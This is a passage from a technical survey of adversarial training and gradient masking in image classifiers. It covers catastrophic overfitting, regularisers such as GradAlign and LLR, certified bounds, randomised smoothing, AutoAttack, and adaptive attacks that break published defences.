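They then reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and its weights, along with the weights on its output, had grown far larger than those of the other three. At most positions in the image its total, including the bias, was negative, so its output was zero. A little random noise turned on nearly half of these positions. For a network with one such filter, the alignment is

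Σ uᵢ² · hᵢ · h′ᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² hᵢ · Σ uᵢ² h′ᵢ )

Here uᵢ is the output weight at position i, hᵢ is 1 if the unit is active there without the noise and 0 otherwise, and h′ᵢ is the same with the noise. Suppose the output weights are equal and the filter is active at 4 of 100 positions without noise, at 50 with noise, and at 2 in both cases. The alignment is then 2/√(4 · 50), or 0.14. In the actual network, setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Like the thresholding filters in the MNIST network, this filter was inactive over most of an image, but much smaller changes could activate it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

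Other papers propose different causes of the collapse. *ZeroGrad* (2021) points to tiny, fragile entries in the input gradient, which FGSM's sign function weights the same as large ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with another one-step attack, so the problem isn't limited to FGSM. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the attack lowers the loss on a few training images before the collapse, and a penalty on these images prevents it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network stops using almost all the features that several classes share. But the paper measured this only after the collapse, so it could be an effect as easily as a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind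 Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. This is close to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had suspected.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

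Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the weights drift towards masking because training neither rewards nor corrects the move.

This is hard to reconcile with the run in which accuracy under FGSM doubled within an epoch, or with the lower training loss that Mądry and colleagues measured for FGSM training. Pan recalculated the network's normalisation statistics before every measurement and reports that the effect disappears without this step, so the recalculation may explain some of the disagreement.

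Pan also found that the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse, which gave a brief warning. Accuracy under three-step PGD, a weak attack, misleadingly rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness.

### A small gradient is not a linear loss

Most remedies change the shape of the loss around each image. The loss is locally linear if the gradient at the image predicts its value throughout the permitted region, whether the slope is steep or gentle. This is easy to confuse with a small gradient, which means only that the loss barely changes right at the image.

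The table compares three loss functions for a single pixel that an attacker may change by any δ between −0.5 and 0.5. The linearity error is the largest gap between the loss and the straight line given by its gradient.

| Loss | Slope at δ = 0 | Linearity error | Loss under FGSM | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2δ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + ReLU(10δ − 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 + 0.2δ | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

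The 1 + 2δ loss is vulnerable but not masked, since FGSM finds its maximum. The loss with the ReLU is just as vulnerable, but its slope is zero until δ passes 0.4, so FGSM returns the pixel unchanged. Only 1 + 0.2δ is robust. A penalty on the size of the gradient would be smaller for the masked loss, whose slope is zero at the unchanged pixel, than for the robust one, whose slope is 0.2. Such a penalty can therefore produce masking, unless something else in training exposes the steep part of the loss.

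The table also helps resolve an apparent contradiction about linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks that are too linear, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training makes the loss more linear. Both can be true because a linear loss is easy to attack if its slope is steep but robust if its slope is gentle. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, too, warned that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

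### GradAlign, curvature and local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the angle between the input gradients g at two nearby points:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( g(x), g(x + η) ) ], with η drawn uniformly from the permitted region

The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, so shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce the penalty. Training with the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

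CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the difference between the two gradients instead:

‖ g(x + hz) − g(x) ‖²

Here z is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. CURE uses this direction because the loss usually curves most along it. The difference between the two gradients can be small because the loss is linear or because both gradients are small, so CURE doesn't rule out a loss that is flat near the image and steep further away.

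Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with each of these penalties and with a penalty on gradient size. The table shows average CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) over five runs, with each model trained and tested at the same budget.

| Training | Unaltered, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
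| FGSM and gradient-size penalty | 77.47 | 46.69 | 56.44 | 13.64 |
| FGSM and CURE | 80.20 | 47.25 | 62.39 | 25.38 |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, accuracy with the gradient-size penalty varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 11.2 points), possibly because some of them had collapsed. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network was 44.54% accurate at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so PGD had overestimated its robustness at 16/255 by about eight points.

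GradAlign can also be hard to tune. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports finding no competitive setting for a wide network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at budgets of 6/255 or more. At each setting tried, the network gave nearly every image the same label in some or all runs.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet experiments, GradAlign brought no benefit because plain FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets up to 6/255. At 6/255, they measured 20.6% accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% for FGSM with a random start. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start. Chance may explain the disagreement, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought repeating their ImageNet runs from other random starting weights would take too much computation.

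Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE to replace adversarial training. They trained ordinary networks for another 20 epochs with the penalty, which needs two backward passes per batch, compared with about ten for a strong attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, and a wide network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. They found no sign of masking in the wide network, which had 41.1% accuracy under a longer PGD attack and 44.5% under the gradient-free attack SPSA.

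Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises the linearity error directly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define this error as

γ = max over δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g(x) |

They prove that no permitted change can alter the loss by more than the change the gradient predicts plus γ:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·g(x) | + γ

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted version of each term on the right. If all three are small, the loss is low throughout the permitted region, with no hidden peak or steep slope. In the three-loss example, this bound on the change is 1 for the steep and masked losses and 0.1 for the robust one. Qin and colleagues measured γ during ordinary adversarial training and found that it was around 10 with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

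The table gives accuracy in percent for wide CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The strongest attack tries each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Unaltered | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

Local linearity regularization (LLR) had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack and lost the least accuracy as the attacks improved, although PGD training scored highest under the first two attacks. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

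LLR still has to search for the δ that maximises the linearity error, using a few steps of gradient descent. This search can fail for the same reason as an attack. In the masked loss from the example, the linearity error also has a slope of zero at δ = 0, so a search that starts there finds no error to penalise. LLR also needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced the network's ReLU units with a smoothed version. With only two search steps, LLR reached 44.50% on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider this worse than GradAlign's 47.58%, although the attacks and architectures differed.

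### Noise and averaged weights

De Jorge and colleagues obtained similar benefits without a penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds strong noise to the image before the gradient step and doesn't clip the result:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∂L/∂x at x + η), with each entry of η drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε

N-FGSM does not clip the perturbation, because clipping would undo part of the gradient step and leave a change that is mostly noise. A pixel can therefore move by up to 3ε. N-FGSM takes as much compute as FGSM with a random start and a third as much as GradAlign, and it matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, it reached 17.12% accuracy.

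These changes are longer on average than FGSM's, so length alone can't explain the collapse. Noise alone gave little robustness, and a longer gradient step without noise still led to collapse. Plots of the loss after N-FGSM training looked as smooth as those after GradAlign, which suggests that training on noisy images keeps the loss nearly linear. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first compared logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results, then found they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise.

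N-FGSM depends on the balance between noise and step size. At ε = 8/255 with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. The default settings failed for a wide network at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN. N-FGSM also falls further behind ten-step PGD training as the perturbation budget grows. *SORA* (2026) lists many other remedies, including several that adjust the attack's step size during training.

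Pan's remedy checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen too far below its best value. Pan added these resets to a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, no run collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs.

Resetting doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore needed a base method that keeps the average robust, and chose one that penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, as adversarial logit pairing did. When Pan instead compared the logits of the attacked image with those of the attack's random starting point, training flattened the gradient that the attack follows and destroyed the network's robustness.

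### Training against several norms

All these methods concern ℓ∞ changes. They don't address networks like the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, whose thresholding filters give real robustness in that norm but mask the gradient in the others. A natural response is to attack each training image in all three norms and train either on the example with the highest loss or on the average loss:

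max( L∞, L₂, L₁ ) or (L∞ + L₂ + L₁) / 3

Here each term is the loss under the attack in that norm. This roughly triples the computation needed for the attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh found that it doesn't reliably prevent masking. If the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks fail to switch on the important pixels, their losses stay low and training doesn't push the network to remove the filters.

Maini and colleagues combined the three norms in one attack. At each step, the attack computes a candidate change for each norm, projects it back into the region that norm permits, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against this attack classified 47.0% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

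Maini and colleagues reported that the attack's step sizes also affect the outcome. If the step for one norm is much larger than the others, that norm will usually produce the highest loss, so training will concentrate on it. A network trained mainly on ℓ∞ changes could then develop thresholding filters and again mask its gradients for the other norms.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds avoid the problem of a misleading gradient because they follow a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose each input of a unit can lie anywhere within rᵢ of a central value cᵢ. The unit's total before the ReLU then lies between

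w·c + b − Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ and w·c + b + Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ

The ReLU replaces any negative end of this range with zero, and the result becomes the input range for the next layer. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is higher than every other class's highest possible logit, no change within the budget can fool the network.

The table applies this to ReLU(0.6x − 0.18), the filter with a threshold of 0.3, for a pixel that starts at 0.

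| Permitted values of x | Total | Output | Slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | −0.18 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.18 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 | 0 |

The slope at 0 is the same in both rows, but the interval shows that a change of 0.5 can activate the unit and a change of 0.3 can't. Training can also minimise the worst loss that the bounds allow. In the second row, the upper end of the output is 0.5w + b. Its derivative is 0.5 with respect to w and 1 with respect to b, so training can adjust the unit even if it is inactive on the unaltered image.

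The two-pixel network from the discussion of thresholding filters had the margin m = 1 − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3) − 0.01 · b. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets each pixel take any value between 0 and 1. Interval bounds give a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 1.4 − 0.01 = −0.41, so they don't certify the network, even though PGD failed to fool it. The true minimum is −0.4, so a successful attack does exist within the budget.

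The bound is slightly too low here because it allows both pixels to reach 1 together, which would exceed the ℓ2 budget. In deep networks the bounds can become much looser, because they treat related quantities as independent. For example, if two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but for x between 0 and 0.5 the bounds give an interval of −0.5 to 0.5. A network can therefore be robust even when its bounds are too wide to prove it.

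Exact verification avoids this looseness by working out which combinations of active and inactive units are possible. Wong and colleagues used it to check that their fast training hadn't masked the gradient. A small MNIST network trained on FGSM with a random start had 97.53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, and the verifier proved it robust on 96.8% of the images. For a network trained on PGD, the figures were 97.66% and 96.7%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for less than 1% of the images on either network. Verification would have taken too long at ε = 0.3, the budget used to train both networks, or for networks trained on larger datasets.

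### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, including one with no gradient at all. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

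R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.64.

The proof uses only the labels of the noisy copies, so masking can't inflate the radius. But the proof covers the majority vote, not the original network. The defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

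### CLEVER: an estimate that masking can inflate

CLEVER is a robustness score that resembles these guarantees but relies on gradients. If a network's margin can't fall faster than a certain rate anywhere near an image, dividing the margin by that rate gives a distance within which no adversarial example exists. CLEVER estimates the rate by measuring gradients at random points near the image and using statistics to extrapolate from them to the largest gradient in the area.

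*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, by Ian Goodfellow, gives a counterexample. It places a staircase function before an undefended network:

h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

The ceil function rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, each pixel value rounds up to a multiple of 1/255, which hardly affects the image. The gradient is zero except at the jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on one. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and rates it as extremely robust, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

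CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the random points CLEVER samples will still miss them.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score avoids saturation in the final layer by using logits, and that its many random points are likely to escape a region where the gradient is masked. It acknowledges that non-differentiable layers remain a concern. The reply is weaker for narrow ramps, and for thresholding filters under an ℓ2 budget, because CLEVER's random points would rarely land on their slopes.

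A gradient can help prove robustness if there is a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates such a limit from the network's layers and uses it to certify a radius around an image. CURE, in contrast, measures curvature in one direction during training and guarantees nothing about the others.

### What a proof costs and covers

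Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. Unlike accuracy under attack, it cannot overestimate true robustness. For the small MNIST networks, the two figures differed by less than a percentage point. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, for larger networks, the guarantees did not match the robustness that adversarial training achieves under attack. This gap comes partly from loose bounds and partly from adversarial examples that attacks miss, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

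Each proof also applies only to its own norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A smoothed classifier with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is therefore certified only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 3/255. Conversely, interval bounds prove that the two-pixel network withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3, but it fails against an ℓ2 change of length 1.

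## 2020–2026: Standard attack suites, adaptive attacks and the models that mislead them

Few published defences come with a proof, so most claims of robustness rest on attacks that the designers chose and tuned themselves. Two papers proposed different remedies. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences with attacks designed for each one and argued that nobody can automate this work. AutoAttack became the usual test for new defences, but it greatly overestimates the robustness of some networks with masked gradients.

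### Automatic step sizes

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running it longer achieves little.

APGD takes large steps early to explore the permitted region and smaller ones later to refine the result. Its first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel across its whole permitted range. It checks its progress at fixed iterations, which in a run of 100 are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step unchanged. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

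APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. On average, automatic steps helped only slightly, with APGD leaving 54.00% accuracy and the best single version of PGD leaving 54.84%. Replacing the cross-entropy loss helped more, lowering accuracy under APGD to 48.53%.

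### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If y is the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits in order, then

DLR = − ( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The minus sign in front makes DLR positive only when the network misclassifies the input. Dividing by another gap between logits cancels any factor that multiplies all the logits. The table shows a network that correctly gives the first of three classes the highest logit, before and after its logits are multiplied by 1,000. The margin loss is the numerator alone, with its minus sign, and resembles the objective that Carlini and Wagner used against distillation.

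| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (5000, 3000, 1000) | 0 after rounding | −2000 | −0.5 |

Both networks classify every image the same way. DLR has the same value for both at every input, so its input gradient is also the same, whereas the second network's cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The margin loss still works here, but its gradient scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could mask it too.

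They demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective. The confident outputs of the 2025 ballot classifiers also gave attackers gradients of exactly zero. But DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't fix this problem in attacks on two-class networks.

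AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn:

Targeted DLR = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The new denominator prevents a case in which the gradient would be zero. With the old denominator, if the network classified the input correctly and the target t had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal. The loss would be −1 whatever the logits were, so it would have no gradient to follow.

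### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the network wrong, rather than maximizing the loss within a perturbation budget. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, then moves towards it. FAB suits only deterministic networks because it returns points very close to the boundary, where a little randomness in the network can restore the right answer.

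Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes within the perturbation budget, keeps those that help the attack, and stops after 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein left out FAB and averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step.

### How far AutoAttack lowered published claims

In the main test, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was the local-linearity network of Qin and colleagues, where AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. In a second test, all nine randomised networks also had lower robust accuracy than reported.

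The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the networks. All use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, except the last, which uses MNIST with a budget of 0.3.

| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CURE | 41.4 | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 | 38.50 |
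| Feature Scatter | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

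Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network. The exception, APGD with the DLR loss, was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. On the network of Pang and colleagues, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with DLR. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, two defenses that had held up under PGD in Gomes's tests, lost more than 20 points of their claimed accuracy, mostly to the targeted attacks.

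On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as the other three attacks on all nine networks tested. It beat APGD by two points against the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, although an attack that doesn't use gradients should be weaker than one that does. This suggests slight gradient masking even in the ℓ∞ norm, where earlier tests had found none.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. They did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

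### Thirteen defences and an attack for each

By 2020, nearly all designers of defences were running adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had made the defences robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They broke all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended network. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

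Designers of defences often tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this happened partly because papers on attacks usually describe only the final, successful version, so they recorded their whole procedure. They looked through each defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail, designed a loss that gradient descent could optimise, ran the attack, and revised the loss based on what went wrong. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

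They grouped the lessons into six themes. The table gives the number of defences that illustrate each one.

| Theme | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the image | 7 |
| Find the few components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier, such as a particular wrong class | 6 |
| Use a loss whose highest values really are successful attacks | 5 |
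| Try different search methods, including gradient-free ones | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when combining a defence with adversarial training | 3 |

The fourth theme is that an attack can fail because it maximises the wrong loss, which better gradients can't fix. Suppose an attacker can reach only two images. On the first, a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.55 and 0, so it misclassifies only the second image. But the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 on the first image and 0.80 on the second, so an attack that maximised it perfectly would return the first. A loss based on the gap between the correct class and the most probable wrong class would rank the second image higher.

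One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, outputs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.81, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0. Two values have jumped by about 0.8, even though the gradient through the third unit was zero before the change. A unit's switching point depends on every other unit in the layer, rather than being fixed as in a thresholding filter, so small changes to an image cause many jumps at once.

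These jumps make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Tramèr and colleagues list this defence under the theme of trying other search methods.

ME-Net, another of the thirteen, processes each image with some randomness before classifying it, and illustrates four of the themes, including the need for a strong attack in adversarial training. Its designers claimed 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 52.8% with it. AutoAttack with averaged gradients lowered these figures to 18.2% and 26.3%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% without ME-Net's processing, although the two evaluations used different numbers of images. As with thermometer encoding, the processing probably weakened the attack used for training.

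### A fixed suite or a new attack each time

Croce and Hein blamed poor evaluations on the lack of a test that works without expert tuning, since even designers who tried to follow the published guidelines had overestimated their defences. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack also makes results comparable, because every network faces the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues replied, in effect, that evaluating a defence requires tuning the attack to it. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. The two positions are compatible unless someone treats an AutoAttack score as the final figure.

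RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy, runs the standard suite AutoAttack on every entry. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, partly to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. It excludes networks that make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

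In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The leading entry, from Bartoldson et al.'s *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first. That paper leaves FAB out of its own tests because the other attacks were much more effective on the networks it examined.

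The second entry shows why the leaderboard needs adaptive attacks. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which appeared to improve on that network by about 1.6 points. APGD combined with BPDA, which replaces that operation when computing the gradient, lowered the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so MeanSparse is just below the unmodified network.

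The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 study kept 59.53% accuracy, so the record has since risen by about 14 points. Bartoldson et al. predict that larger networks and more data will raise it slowly to a plateau near 90%. They estimate that people would also reach only about 90% on these images, because an image sometimes stops matching its original label after a permitted change.

### A front end that hides the gradient

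AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with a gradient-free one so that each can succeed where the other fails. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a simple way to defeat both. They placed a small convolutional network, originally designed to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. They then trained only this front end, using adversarial training with PGD, for at most one pass through the data at a learning rate of around one millionth.

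The result looked robust to gradient attacks and kept its accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for each query. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on 500 test images with ε = 8/255. BPDA here means PGD that treats the front end as the identity when computing gradients.

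| Defence | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | – |
| Front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random choice of three networks with front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops gradient attacks but not query attacks. Adding randomness, which alone stops only query attacks, makes the model resist both, although almost none of the measured accuracy reflects real robustness. Randomness probably interferes with query attacks because successive outputs come from different networks. If two networks give losses of 0.10 and 0.30 on the same image, an attacker can't easily detect a change that raises the loss by 0.001. AutoAttack's option for randomised defences averages gradients to remove this noise, but averaging masked gradients doesn't make them useful.

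The most misleading ensemble used classifiers that the researchers had first adversarially trained with a small budget. In the next table, "transfer" means adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without their front ends and then given to the full defence.

| Defence | Classifier's training budget | Unaltered | APGD and other gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
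| One network | 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| One network | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

The ensemble's score of 90.8% was about 20 points above the best RobustBench entry at the time. AutoAttack also wrongly ranks the ensemble trained at 8/255 below the other one, although it is much more robust to transferred examples. RobustBench would have rejected both ensembles because they are randomized, but a researcher running AutoAttack alone gets only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss.

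AutoAttack does work against some random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built others from three different architectures, using adversarial training but no front ends. These ensembles kept about 65% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average accuracy of their members when attacked separately.

The evidence for masking is strong. Accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, which lets an attacker replace the whole image, and ignoring the front end's gradient made the attack effective again. The cause of the masking is less clear. The front end has no rounding step, and its skip connection, which adds the original image to the network's output, normally helps gradients pass through. The researchers checked for numerical faults and found none that explained the result.

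A front end can leave an image almost unchanged and still distort the gradient. For a single pixel x, the function f(x) = x − 0.002 · sin(1000x) changes the value by at most 0.002, but its slope at zero is 1 − 2 = −1, so the gradient there has the wrong sign. Nobody has shown that the trained front ends behave like this function, but the example explains why BPDA with the identity can work so well.

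The training procedure also leaves few other ways to lower the loss. The classifier's weights are fixed, and a front end that barely alters the image can't remove much of a perturbation, but it can change which perturbation PGD finds. On this reading, the front end learned to mask gradients while being trained against a multi-step attack. Boytsov and colleagues reproduced the effect in every attempt, on three datasets and with several kinds of classifier.

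### SABRE and the reversed gradient

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and about 100% accurate under its designers' own attack. Carlini changed one character in the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%. He does not name the defence, but the details match SABRE, which he had examined at length in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

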